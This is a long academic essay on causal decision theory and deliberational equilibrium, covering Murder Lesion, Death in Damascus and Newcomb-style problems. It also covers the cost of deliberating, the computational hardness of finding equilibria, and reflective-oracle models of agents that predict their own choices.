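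In the paper's example, an agent can take one of two boxes now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already detected which box she will end up taking, and the experimenters have put $1 million in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 is no evidence about what the scan detected and doesn't affect which box she will take.

If the scan is 99 per cent reliable, accepting the $1,000 is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000. But for at least one of the boxes, her credence that it holds the million must be one half or more, so taking that box now is worth at least $500,000. Under causal decision theory, she should therefore refuse the $1,000. Armendt's and Joyce's versions give the same result, since her credence that she will accept the money is zero in every equilibrium.

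One objection is that she could accept the $1,000 and then take the box she favours now. According to the paper, this isn't one of her present options, because she can't bind her later self. The paper concludes that causal decision theory is wrong, because the only effect of accepting the money is to make her $1,000 richer.

The same reasoning applies to the man in Damascus. Death's predictions are right nine times in ten, so a later choice gives him a 0.1 chance of survival, whichever city he chooses. Going at once to the city that currently has the higher expected utility is worth at least 0.5. If "think longer" is an option, and he values it as causal decision theory values other later choices, he should leave immediately, however little time and computation more thinking would take. Under Armendt's test, he would never continue deliberating.

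If the man could control his later choices, deliberating would carry no penalty. He could resolve now to think for an hour and then ride, and that plan would be worth exactly as much as riding now. But deliberating wouldn't gain him anything either, so if he placed even the slightest value on his time, riding now would be better.

Joyce could reply that an agent should meet Full Information whether or not she expects to gain by it. She would then have to deliberate whenever doing so took no time or computation, despite these figures, but this requirement wouldn't determine how much time or computation she should use when deliberation did require them.

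### Whether the first credence was already wrong

A natural reply to the argument from foreseeable shifts is that if the agent knows reflection will take her credence in the lesion to 0.25, then 0.20 was never the right credence. She should not use it to work out the value of deliberating, or of anything else.

Two trades guarantee her a loss, which shows that something is wrong. A ticket pays $100 if she has the lesion. At a credence of 0.20, she thinks $20 is a fair price and sells one. At equilibrium, she thinks $25 is fair and buys it back, losing $5 whether or not she has the lesion. Skyrms notes that anyone who violates condition (M) is exposed to such losses, even against a bettor with no extra information.

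But the bet doesn't show which credence is wrong. Suppose a thousand people drawn at random face the despot, all with the same beliefs, values and rule for revising credences. About 200 of them have the lesion. All thousand calculate that shooting is ahead by 2, so the calculation doesn't distinguish those who have the lesion from those who don't. If they all deliberate to equilibrium, each will have a credence of 0.25 that they have the lesion, but still only about 200 will have it. Their initial credences matched the proportion with the lesion, so deliberation has made their credences less accurate.

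In this example the mistake is in the revision. Joyce allows a free agent some latitude in her beliefs about her own acts because those beliefs can help make themselves true, but believing that she has a lesion doesn't give her one. He could reply that his argument wasn't meant for people whose evaluations provide no evidence about whether they have the lesion.

So the reply succeeds only if the agent has independent reason to think that her leanings are informative. She might know, for example, that people with the lesion respond more strongly than others to finding that shooting is ahead. She would then learn something by observing how strongly she responded, and because the result would be uncertain beforehand, Good's theorem could apply. She gets no such evidence from a shift that the rule determines in advance.

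### Stopping at option C

The man with option C has more to gain from thinking, at least in retrospect. If he stops at once and takes C, he loses 2 by equilibrium standards.

By his initial credences, he does worse by continuing to deliberate. Even if he were sure to end up staying in Damascus, he would be giving up C, worth 9.4, for an act worth 9. Tossing a fair coin between the two cities would have an expected value of only 5, because riding is worth 1. Continuing looks better than stopping from the equilibrium standpoint but worse from the initial one, whereas in Murder Lesion it looks better from neither. He can't decide whether to continue by averaging over what he might learn, as he could with ordinary evidence.

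The man has some reason to distrust his initial standpoint. He begins with a credence of 0.85 that he will ride to Aleppo, although he expects to do what he thinks best and Aleppo is his worst option by a wide margin. He can notice this mismatch without knowing where the equilibrium is. The agent in Murder Lesion also doubts that she will do what she thinks best, but the statistics support her doubt, while nothing in the man's problem supports his.

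### Deciding how long to decide

An agent who could think longer has to estimate the value of doing so, which itself takes time. She could first consider whether the estimate is worth making, but that takes time as well. In a 1991 article, *How to Decide How to Decide How to…*, the economist Barton Lipman modelled this regress as a hierarchy of decisions about how to decide, and gave conditions under which the hierarchy has a limit at which a further level makes no difference. This shows that the regress need not be incoherent, but it doesn't give an agent with a minute left a way to find the limit.

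The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald took a more practical approach in their 1991 work on the value of computation. Their agent treats a calculation as an act and weighs the expected improvement in her eventual choice against the calculation's drawbacks, mainly the time it takes. She stops when no available calculation has an expected benefit that outweighs its drawbacks. Since calculating the benefit exactly would restart the regress, she estimates it roughly, for example by assuming that she will act after one more step.

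To apply this to Murder Lesion, we can measure a revision's benefit by how much worse the previously favored act is than the alternative under the new credences. Under Joyce's rule, an agent who starts at 0.24 finds that shooting has the higher expected utility at every stage. No single revision changes her choice, so none has any value, and she should shoot at once. An agent who starts at 0.5 should refrain at once for the same reason.

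The faster rule, with its power of 8, gives a stranger result. The first four revisions put the previously favoured act behind by 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.05. Suppose she can estimate these benefits accurately and without cost. What she does then depends on the price of a revision:

| Price of a revision | Revisions made | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | Shoot |
| 0.50 | 1 | Refrain |
| 0.20 | 2 | Shoot |
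| 0.10 | 3 | Refrain |

Here, when computation takes less effort, she only alternates and gets no closer to the right choice. The method assumes that her calculations improve her estimates of something they don't affect, but her revisions change the utilities she is trying to estimate. Over four revisions, the apparent benefits add up to 1.05, while the value of her favoured act falls from 2 to 0.05.

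The method does better with option C, but only if thinking takes little effort. The man's first revision puts D ahead of C by 0.18. If that gain outweighs the effort of revising, he revises, then stays in Damascus because no single further step would change his choice. If the effort outweighs the gain, he takes C, a mistake that loses him 2 by equilibrium standards. An agent who looks only one step ahead misses benefits that take several steps to appear.

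### Judging the whole procedure

Skyrms warns against justifying a long deliberation one step at a time. Suppose free information is always available and the agent can always put off acting. Good's theorem then seems to support each postponement, but an agent who always postpones never acts. Skyrms concludes that one must evaluate whole strategies for deliberating, including the chance that they never lead to a decision.

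He illustrates this with an agent who must choose one of three shells. A very good predictor has put money under them, depending on which shell he expected her to choose. If he expected the first, he put 10 cents under it and nothing under the others. If he expected the second, he put $10 under it and $100 under the third. If he expected the third, he put $20 under it and $200 under the second. The agent is nearly certain that she won't choose the first shell, and thinks she is equally likely to choose either of the others.

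Treating the predictor as perfect, she values the second shell at about $105 and the third at about $60. If she deliberates continuously, she will end up undecided between them, with a credence of about two thirds that she will choose the second. Joyce would let her pick at that point. Skyrms supposes that she can't, and that she gets nothing if she fails to choose, so she would do better to take the second shell at once. Looking for a stable decision would also serve her badly, because the only stable decision is to choose the first shell and collect 10 cents.

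One safeguard he mentions is a time limit. If the agent hasn't selected an act by then, she performs the mixed act that corresponds to her state of indecision. This guarantees a decision, but it doesn't help if someone punishes randomizing.

In the 1990s, Russell and Devika Subramanian developed the idea of judging whole procedures, known in computer science as bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better on average in the same environment. This ends the regress for the agent, who only needs to run the program. The designer must still compare programs, which may be very hard.

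### When indecision is punished

Schwarz's cases of fatal indecision show how evaluating decision procedures can help. A man who simply chooses a city has a 40 per cent chance of survival, but he has no chance if he deliberates until he is evenly undecided. In one case Death foresees where he will end up, and in another Death's sister kills him for being unsure.

Causal decision theory can count the sister's threat like any other harm, because the man's uncertainty would cause his death. Under the theory, he should choose a city before he becomes unsure. But once he has decided to ride, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that Death is in Aleppo, and staying looks better by 0.2. If he changes his mind, he will have the same reason to change it back. Each reconsideration looks worthwhile, but enough of them, in small enough steps, will leave him evenly unsure and exposed to the sister's threat.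 He needs a procedure that stops at the first decision, even though he will then believe that the other city would have been better.

Schwarz is tempted to permit this because the man knows the same objection would count against either city. He also suggests evaluating "ride or stay" as a single coarse option. If that option would still look better than remaining undecided, supposing the man had chosen it, he could restrict himself to the two cities and take either.

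In a comment on the post, Gallow objects to counting indecision as a further option. If indecision means certain death, there is still an equilibrium in which the man gives no credence to indecision and one half to each city. But having those credences seems to be the state of indecision he should avoid, so the theory would both require it and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but replies that any theory that allows indecision as a solution must count its penalties. Once the theory counts them, the even split is no longer an equilibrium.

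### Procedures that a predictor responds to

Judging procedures by their results conflicts with causal decision theory when the results depend on what a predictor has already done. If the man with option C deliberates to equilibrium and then picks a city, he will get 0, because Death will have foreseen his choice perfectly. If he stops after one evaluation and takes C, the book is equally likely to list either city, and he can expect 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 5 = 3. Stopping early does better, although it leads him to the one option that the equilibrium excludes.

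A causal decision theorist can't accept that comparison, because by the same standard a procedure of taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem beats a procedure of taking both. She has to judge a procedure by what adopting it would cause, which depends on when the agent adopts it. If the predictor hasn't yet made his prediction and will base it on the procedure, adopting the right procedure causes a more favorable prediction, but adopting it after the prediction has no such effect.

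As Maher found, causal decision theory may recommend against its own use for later choices. Someone who advises the man before Death fills in the book should tell him to take C and not reconsider. If she advises him after Death has finished the book, and he already expects to take C, she should tell him that either city is better than C by 2.

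## Computing the equilibrium directly, and the advice to just pick

An agent without time for a long series of revisions might calculate the equilibrium directly and use it to decide. Or she might notice that her options will end up tied and just pick one. Both shortcuts work well with two acts. With many acts, the calculation can become intractable, and an agent who picks without calculating may choose an option that the equilibrium excludes.

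### Two acts

In Murder Lesion, shooting and refraining are equally good when the agent's credence in the lesion is 1/4. If she keeps her conditional credences fixed, she needs the credence x in shooting for which

(2/3)x + (1/19)(1 − x) = 1/4.

Multiplying both sides by 228 gives 152x + 12(1 − x) = 57, so 140x = 45 and x = 9/28. This takes a minute by hand, whereas under Joyce's rule she needed 29 revisions just to bring the lead below 0.01.

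The method works for any two acts, A and B. Let d(A) be A's lead over B on the supposition that she does A, and d(B) be B's lead over A on the supposition that she does B. If x is her credence in A, then A's current lead is x · d(A) − (1 − x) · d(B), which is zero when

x = d(B) / (d(A) + d(B)).

In Murder Lesion, d(shoot) is −16.7 and d(refrain) is −7.9, so x is 7.9/24.6, or 0.321. Gallow's rule requires comparing the same two figures, so anyone who can apply it can also find the equilibrium with one more division.

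The kind of problem she has depends on the signs of the two figures. If both are negative, neither act is ratifiable and the formula gives the only equilibrium. If one is positive and the other negative, as in Newcomb's problem, the same act has the higher expected utility whatever her credences are. If both are positive, there is an equilibrium where she is certain of one act, another where she is certain of the other, and a third in between. For the man who needs the doctor, the figures are 0.82 for Aleppo and 0.62 for Damascus, so the third equilibrium is at 0.62/1.44, or 0.43.

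That third equilibrium is unstable, since gradual deliberation would take him away from it unless he started exactly on it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) distinguishes stable from unstable equilibria in a version of Newcomb's problem. It also compares the equilibria by causal expected utility, and treats a higher utility as a good reason to adopt one. Solving the equation doesn't show whether the solution is stable, so an agent who cares about stability has to check separately.

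### Knowing the equilibrium and being in it

An agent who has solved the equation knows that a credence of 9/28 (about 0.32) in shooting would make the two acts equally good, but her own credence may still be 0.24.

Arntzenius requires her to have the equilibrium credence, because on his view having it is the decision, so calculating it helps her only if she can then adopt it. Joyce also wants her to correct her beliefs before she acts on her evaluations. But on his view the permissible acts are those with positive credence in equilibrium, and she can identify them from the calculation alone. Armendt's unadorned theory requires neither the calculation nor the credence.

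She may find it harder to adopt the credence than to calculate it, because a credence in her own act is a prediction. Suppose she knows from experience that when two options seem equally good, she picks the bolder one half the time. She should then expect to shoot with probability 0.5. If her whims are as closely tied to the lesion as the statistics suggest, her credence in the lesion becomes 0.36, which makes refraining better by 4.39, so she is no longer in equilibrium.

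Joyce could answer that a free agent's beliefs about her own acts need not match her record. The agent could also toss a coin, but then her act would no longer be evidence about the lesion, and the equation she solved would no longer describe her. Armendt says the connection between an agent's equilibrium beliefs and the option she takes raises interesting questions, which he leaves for another occasion.

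### The advice to just pick

Armendt thinks an agent can usually skip calculating the equilibrium. Once she sees that a problem is unstable and that deliberation would end in a tie, she can "just go ahead and pick". In equilibrium, all ways of breaking the tie are equally good, including randomizing if the problem allows it. Armendt doesn't claim the idea as his own, since people have often made the point in conversation.

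To use the heuristic in Murder Lesion, the agent only needs to see that each act looks worse once she supposes that she will do it, and she can see this without calculating the figure of 9/28. Armendt thinks a couple of steps of deliberation are enough to show many people this, and that someone who has read about such problems may recognize one on sight. The heuristic is therefore useful advice for an agent with a few seconds left.

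He says that all three accounts can endorse the heuristic, but it fits his own theory awkwardly. At a credence of 0.24, shooting is ahead by 2. If the agent picks refraining, she chooses the act that ranks lower on her current credences, and unadorned causal decision theory counts that as the wrong act. Armendt could reply that recognizing the tie changes her credences. But she can know that the acts are tied at some credence without knowing which one, so she has no particular value to move to. It seems better to treat picking as a rule of thumb that sometimes departs from the theory. By her own figures, she loses at most 2 when it does.

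Armendt admits that an agent may fail to recognize an unstable problem, or may think she has one when she doesn't. He accepts this risk, remarking that rational players would be very slow at poker if they could use only guaranteed heuristics.

The second mistake could happen if Death's predictions are right only six times in ten and the unpleasant ride takes 0.25 off the value of going to Aleppo. The man may still reason that if he stays, Death is probably in Damascus. If he is sure that he will stay, staying is worth 0.40 and riding 0.35, and if he is sure that he will ride, the values are 0.60 and 0.15. Staying is therefore better at every credence, so if he tosses a coin because he recognizes the story, he has an even chance of making the wrong choice.

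He can avoid the mistake by working out the lead of each act on the supposition that he does it. But with two acts, he can get the equilibrium from those figures with one division, so the heuristic saves him only that step. It would save much more effort in a problem with many options, though Armendt warns that he may then also need other heuristics to rule out the options an equilibrium excludes.

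### Picking the wrong option

The case of the man with option C shows that the advice to just pick is not enough on its own. C is ahead in his first evaluation, and D is ahead in his second. If he concludes that the problem is unstable and picks at random among all three options, he has a one in three chance of taking C, which is worth 3 in equilibrium, while each city is worth 5.

He might try to eliminate an option first. Riding to Aleppo has come last in both evaluations, so he drops it and picks between C and staying in Damascus. But the equilibrium permits riding to Aleppo and excludes only C, and his chance of taking C has now risen to one half.

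Other simple tests also fail. C is better than either city if the book lists Aleppo, so neither city is at least as good as C in both states. He also can't keep only the ratifiable options, because there aren't any.

He can go through every set of options that might be tied for best. The table gives the causal expected utility of each option, assuming he takes the option at the head of the column.

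| Option | Supposing A | Supposing D | Supposing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 11 | −5 | 3 |

No option is best in its own column, so he can't be certain of any one of them in equilibrium. A and C are tied at 4.2 when his credence that the book lists Aleppo is 15/26, but D is then worth 5.8. D and C are tied only when that credence is 5/6, and it can't be above 1/2 if he is sure that he won't ride. A and D are tied only at 1/2, where C is worth 2 less than either. So all three are never tied, and the only equilibrium is between A and D.

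With three options, he has seven sets to check. Each additional option roughly doubles the number, so ten options give 1,023 sets and thirty give more than a billion.

### The problem as a game

The table has a general form. Write M(a, b) for the causal expected utility of act a on the supposition that the agent does b:

M(a, b) = Σ P(K | b) · u(a, K), summed over the states K.

If her conditional credences stay fixed, the current utility of a is the average of its row, weighted by her act credences:

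U(a) = Σ M(a, b) · P(b), summed over the acts b.

She is in equilibrium when every act with positive credence has the highest utility on those same credences.

Game theorists study the same condition as symmetric Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. Each player chooses one of the acts, and a player who chooses a against an opponent who chooses b receives M(a, b). In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy, which may involve randomizing, is a best reply to the other's. The equilibrium is symmetric if both players use the same probabilities. The probabilities in this game's symmetric equilibria are exactly the agent's equilibrium credences, although her own problem has no second player.

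Any table of numbers can arise in this way. Suppose a perfect predictor has one possible prediction for each act. Then M(a, b) is the payoff of act a when she has predicted b, and that payoff can be any number. If she is right only nine times in ten and her errors are spread evenly over the other acts, one can still find payoffs that produce any chosen table. So a general method for finding a deliberator's equilibria would also find the symmetric equilibria of every symmetric two-player game.

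It would solve the other two-player games too. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, use the well-known fact that any two-player game can be turned into a symmetric one without losing its equilibria. A standard construction adds a constant to the payoffs to make them all positive, and gives the deliberator one act for each strategy of each player. An act pays 0 if the predicted act is one of the same player's strategies. Otherwise it pays that player's adjusted payoff against the predicted act. In equilibrium, the deliberator gives some credence to acts from both players. Her credences in each player's acts, rescaled to add up to 1, are that player's equilibrium strategy in the original game.

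All of this assumes fixed conditional credences. Under Joyce's "constrained" method, the table changes as the agent's act credences change, so the results that follow don't apply directly.

### Finding an equilibrium

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class of such problems is called P. Here the size depends mainly on the number of acts.

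An equilibrium always exists, so the difficulty is in finding it. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems of this kind, called PPAD. Its standard example, End-of-a-Line, involves a huge number of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program gives the neighbours of any point. Given one point with an arrow out of it but none into it, the task is to find another point where a line begins or ends. There must be one, because the line from the given point can't return to a point it has already visited and must eventually stop. But if each point has a name of 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ points, and following the line could take too long to be practical.

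A problem belongs to PPAD if one can quickly translate it into End-of-a-Line. It is PPAD-complete if one can also quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has found one or proved that there is none.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended the result to two-player games, the case that matters for a deliberator, in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly, no method can quickly find an equilibrium in every decision problem with many acts.

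The proof for four players encodes Brouwer fixed points, the kind that Brouwer's theorem guarantees, as equilibria of a game. A fast general method for finding equilibria would therefore also find such fixed points quickly. Arntzenius used the same theorem to show that the agent always has an equilibrium.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm is the classic way to calculate an exact equilibrium of a two-player game. It moves from one candidate to the next along a path that must end at an equilibrium, but in the worst case the number of moves grows exponentially with the size of the game.

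### The best equilibrium

Arntzenius also requires that the agent be in an equilibrium at least as good as any other. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that several questions about which equilibria a game has are NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any yes-or-no problem for which one can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm strengthened most of these results with a single construction.

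One problem in NP is deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or y" and "not-x or not-y", and it can be true if some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause. With 50 variables, there are more than 10¹⁵ assignments to try.

Conitzer and Sandholm turn a formula with n variables into a game, which we can restate as a decision problem with a perfect predictor. The agent can do one of three kinds of thing:

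- She can decline to play. This is worth 0 if the predictor foresaw it and 1 otherwise.
- She can make a claim about one variable, such as "x is true". This is worth 1 if the predictor foresaw any claim except the opposite one, and −2 otherwise.
- She can challenge a clause. This is worth 2 if the claim that the predictor foresaw doesn't satisfy the clause, 2 − n if it does, and −2 if the predictor didn't foresee a claim. She can challenge a variable on similar terms, which ensures that in equilibrium she can't neglect any variable.

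Certainty that she will decline is always an equilibrium, worth 0. If the formula can be true, each way of making it true gives her another equilibrium, worth 1, in which she divides her credence equally among the n matching claims. She has no other equilibria.

For the two-clause formula above, if the agent is evenly divided between "x is true" and "y is false", both claims are worth 1 and no challenge is worth more. If she is evenly divided between "x is true" and "y is true", challenging the second clause is worth 2, so she isn't in equilibrium. An agent who could always find her best equilibrium could therefore tell whether any given formula can be true. Every equilibrium in the construction is symmetric, so the result applies directly to a single deliberator.

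The same construction shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether a problem has more than one equilibrium, or whether a given act has positive credence in any of them. Because the second question is hard, there is probably no quick general test for weeding out options like C before picking. An agent can avoid the test by picking from the acts that are tied in one equilibrium, but she has to find that equilibrium first.

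### Deliberation as a way of computing

Step-by-step deliberation is also a way to compute an equilibrium. Each revision under the Darwin or Nash rule takes little work, and these hardness results don't exclude a rule that always leads to equilibrium after an enormous number of easy steps, but nobody knows of one. The Darwin rule fails to reach equilibrium in rock, paper, scissors, and Biggar and colleagues note that the continuous form of the Nash rule cycles in some other games.

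In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule works for a certain variant of rock, paper, scissors. Their standard of success is strict: the equilibria must be exactly the states to which the process can return when arbitrarily small errors are allowed along the way. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, which has a hole in the middle. If a rule met the standard, the space of all pairs of strategies would also need to have a hole, but it has none.

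The theorem concerns pairs of players, and the two players use different strategies at most points on the loop. Only two of the equilibria are symmetric. A lone deliberator with this game's table can move straight towards certainty that she will do her first act, because it is always at least as good as the others. But if we list both players' strategies as her acts, in the way described earlier, she has six acts and her equilibria again form a loop. The same argument then shows that no rule of this kind meets the standard.

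This result is weaker than it first appears. Biggar and colleagues point out that the game depends on exact coincidences among its payoffs, which almost any small change would destroy. The theorem also does not cover rules that use chance, and Milionis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these almost certainly reach approximate equilibria. An agent may also be content to reach any one equilibrium, and a rule that moves her straight towards a chosen equilibrium will get her there from any starting point.

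To follow that rule, however, she has to know where the equilibrium is, and Biggar and colleagues prove that she can't avoid this. If she knew only the direction in which to move, she could draw a line in that direction and look for an equilibrium on it. Along the line, the condition that an act is no better than the status quo becomes a quadratic inequality in one unknown. There is one inequality for each act, and she can solve them all quickly. So if the direction were always quick to compute, the equilibrium would be too, and P would equal PPAD.

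They conjecture more generally that P equals PPAD if any rule that converges in all games has steps that are quick to compute. This remains unproved, and they show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

### Equilibria for an agent who forgets

A different problem for a single causal decision theorist is easier. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies players who forget things they once knew, such as an absent-minded driver who passes several identical exits and can't tell which one he has reached. If he follows causal decision theory, he treats his actions at the other exits as fixed when he considers leaving at this one. He is in equilibrium when no change at a single exit would improve his prospects.

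With several players, finding an equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-complete. Tewolde and colleagues show that it is no harder than that by applying a function with the same form as the Nash rule with k = 1 to every situation in which a player may have to choose. With one player, the problem belongs to CLS, a subclass of PPAD that most researchers believe is smaller. The one-player problem can be solved in polynomial time if the permitted error shrinks no faster than polynomially as the game grows.

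The one-player case is easier because all of the driver's choices contribute to the same payoff. He can look for an equilibrium by making small changes that raise his expected payoff until no such change remains. The man facing Death can't search this way, because an act's value falls as he leans towards it. In rock, paper, scissors, an agent who keeps moving towards a better act can end up back where she started. The one-player result therefore doesn't make her equilibrium any easier to find.

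Tewolde and colleagues find that causal equilibria are generally easier to compute than evidential ones, and ask whether causal reasoning therefore suits agents with limited computing power. For problems with predictors, however, the evidential answer is easier to compute. Under evidential decision theory, the value of each act a is M(a, a), so an agent with fixed conditional credences can calculate one value per act and choose the act with the highest, without having to find an equilibrium.

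### What hardness leaves open

These results describe how the computation needed in the worst case grows with the size of the problem, and they depend on unproved assumptions, such as that P and PPAD differ. They imply little about small problems. With twenty acts, an agent has about a million sets of acts to check, each with at most a few dozen equations and inequalities. A computer can do this routinely, but a person who must leave by dawn could not do it by hand. Most of the cases in this literature have two or three acts.

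A large problem may also have a structure that makes it easier to solve. Linear programming can solve any two-player game in which one player wins what the other loses, such as rock, paper, scissors, in polynomial time. But the hard cases don't seem to depend on finely tuned payoffs. Chen, Deng and Teng show in *Computing Nash Equilibria* that small random changes to the payoffs are unlikely to make the problem tractable in general.

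Ordinary choices can involve large numbers of acts. If the man in Damascus has to visit ten towns and Death has predicted the order, he has 3,628,800 acts, and his payoff table has more than 13 trillion entries. The general theorems don't settle whether this problem is hard, because that depends on its payoffs.

If an agent would need centuries to work out her equilibrium, that information is not freely available to her in any practical sense. Joyce's Full Information principle therefore does not apply in the problems where equilibrium is hardest to find.

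### Almost in equilibrium

She might settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no act is better than the status quo by more than a tolerance ε, with all utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a simple algorithm for this. If we drew acts at random, using the exact equilibrium credences as probabilities, then after enough draws the frequencies, taken as credences, would give each act almost the utility it has in equilibrium. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of acts, so some fairly short list of acts, with repeats allowed, must yield an approximate equilibrium. The algorithm tries every list of that length.

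For a fixed tolerance and n acts, the running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that if End-of-a-Line takes exponential time, then for some fixed tolerance no algorithm can do much better. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete again if the tolerance has to shrink as a power of n.

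These growth rates don't show which method is faster in small cases. With twenty acts and a tolerance of 0.1, a standard sampling bound requires about 740 draws, and there are more than 10³⁷ lists of that length to search. Checking a million sets of acts for an exact equilibrium is far quicker.

In an approximate equilibrium, the agent's options are also not tied. In Murder Lesion, utilities run from −30 to 10, a range of 40. At the agent's starting credence of 0.24, shooting is better than the status quo by 1.52, or 0.038 of that range. With a tolerance of 0.04, she is therefore in an approximate equilibrium before she deliberates. But she still strictly prefers shooting, and Joyce and Armendt disagree about whether she may act on that preference.

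The agent could treat differences within the tolerance as ties, and pick. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is perfect and she is certain that she will take only the opaque box. Taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 to her, and taking both boxes would be worth $1,001,000. The difference is less than a thousandth of the range of payoffs, so at a tolerance of 0.001 she is in an approximate equilibrium and may leave the $1,000 behind. The same could happen at a stricter tolerance if the transparent box held a small enough sum.

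A causal decision theorist can block this by first discarding any act that is worse than another in every state. This doesn't help the man with option C, because C is the best option if the book lists Aleppo. If he is certain that he will take C, then C falls short of each city by 2 on a range of 16, so certainty of taking C counts as an approximate equilibrium at a tolerance of one eighth.

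## Formal models of agents that predict their own choices

A computer can do the arithmetic of deliberation much faster than a man who must leave by dawn. To deliberate to equilibrium, an artificial agent would need five things:

1. A credence about its own next act.
2. Access to that credence, so that it can use the number when it evaluates its options.
3. A way to revise the credence after each evaluation.
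4. A rule for when to stop.
5. A way to act when the credence settles somewhere between 0 and 1.

In a small problem, a short program can have all five. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.30 that it will ride to Aleppo, and its programmer has specified that Death's book lists Aleppo with probability 0.1 + 0.8x when the program's credence is x. The program revises its credence by the Nash rule with k = 1 and stops when the two cities' expected utilities differ by less than 0.01. It reaches this approximate equilibrium after six revisions, then draws a random number and rides to Aleppo with probability 0.496. The stored credence is an accurate forecast because the program uses that same number to choose.

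The programmer did the hard part by supplying the formula for the book. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent would have to work out what others can predict about it, while some of those others may be working out what the agent will predict about them.

### Whether a deliberator can have act credences

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi would object to the first item on the list. Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to assign subjective probabilities to things a person can bring about as she pleases. Part of the case against act credences concerns betting. Suppose the agent facing Newcomb's two boxes has a credence of 0.3 that she will take both, and is offered a $50 ticket that pays $100 if she does. By her credence the ticket is worth only $30, so she should refuse it. But she can buy it and then take both boxes, which gains her $50 for certain. She would buy it whatever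 her credence was, so we can't infer from the purchase what she expected to do.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty to Frank Ramsey's account of credence, which defines a credence as a disposition to accept some bets and refuse others. On that account, an agent can have a credence about what she will do next year, but not about the act she is choosing now. Joyce can say that she does have a credence about that act, and that bets fail to measure it, only because he doesn't define credence as Ramsey did.

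Joyce holds that deciding on an act partly consists in coming to believe that one will do it. An agent becomes more confident that she will decide on an act as the act looks better to her, and Joyce says that deliberation ordinarily ends when she is certain of one act. In Death in Damascus, deliberation settles without making her certain of any act, so she also needs the fifth item on the list.

Liu and Price think Joyce's disagreement with Ramsey and Levi is mostly about words. Both sides accept that a deliberating agent has attitudes to her possible acts and need not base them on her past behaviour. Joyce counts these attitudes as beliefs, whereas Ramsey and Levi count them as intentions. Liu and Price explain the agreement by what philosophers call transparency, meaning that a person asked what she is about to do normally considers what she has reason to do, not her track record.

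In a footnote, they apply this to deliberation in steps. Someone on Ramsey's side can allow an agent to form a partial intention, and then a credence based on it, before she takes the next step. Skyrms's model needs little more than that, so a follower of Levi may be able to use it after all.

For a program, the source of the stored number matters more than whether we call it a belief. Liu and Price imagine a man whose phone assistant, Siri, forecasts his acts from his bookings, purchases and "likes". Suppose Siri gives a probability of 0.7 that the man in Damascus will stay, and Death filled in his book from the same records. The man should then ride. When he notices that he is about to ride, he has no reason to reconsider, because the records haven't changed. His problem is unstable only if Death also foresaw what he would do after consulting Siri. In that case, Siri's forecast has to account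 for the man's response to it in order to be accurate.

### Doing the opposite of the forecast

If the man always does the opposite of what Siri forecasts, Siri can't give him a correct forecast that names one city, even with more computing power. This is a diagonal argument, the kind logicians use to show that certain programs can't exist.

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use the game Matching Pennies to explain the problem. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. If each could predict the other correctly, whichever was going to lose would switch, making the other's prediction wrong.

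Fallenstein and colleagues remove the contradiction by allowing some answers to be random. They imagine an oracle, a device that any program can query. Given a program M and a number p, the oracle answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may itself query the oracle. An oracle is reflective if it always returns "yes" when the probability is above p and "no" when it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

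Now take a program that queries the oracle about itself, with p = 1/2, and does the opposite of what the oracle answers, outputting 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Let q be the probability of "yes", so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer "yes", so 1 − q would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer "no", so 1 − q would be 1, also a contradiction. Therefore q = 1/2, and the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, in which case the oracle may give either answer.

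### A causal decision theorist with an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. To evaluate an act, the agent considers what would happen if its own output were replaced by that act while the rest of the world stayed the same. With two acts, 1 and 0, and utilities between 0 and 1, they define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

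(U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2.

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. The agent makes one query to the oracle, asking whether this probability is above 1/2, and does act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no. One can prove that the agent maximizes causal expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on that query.

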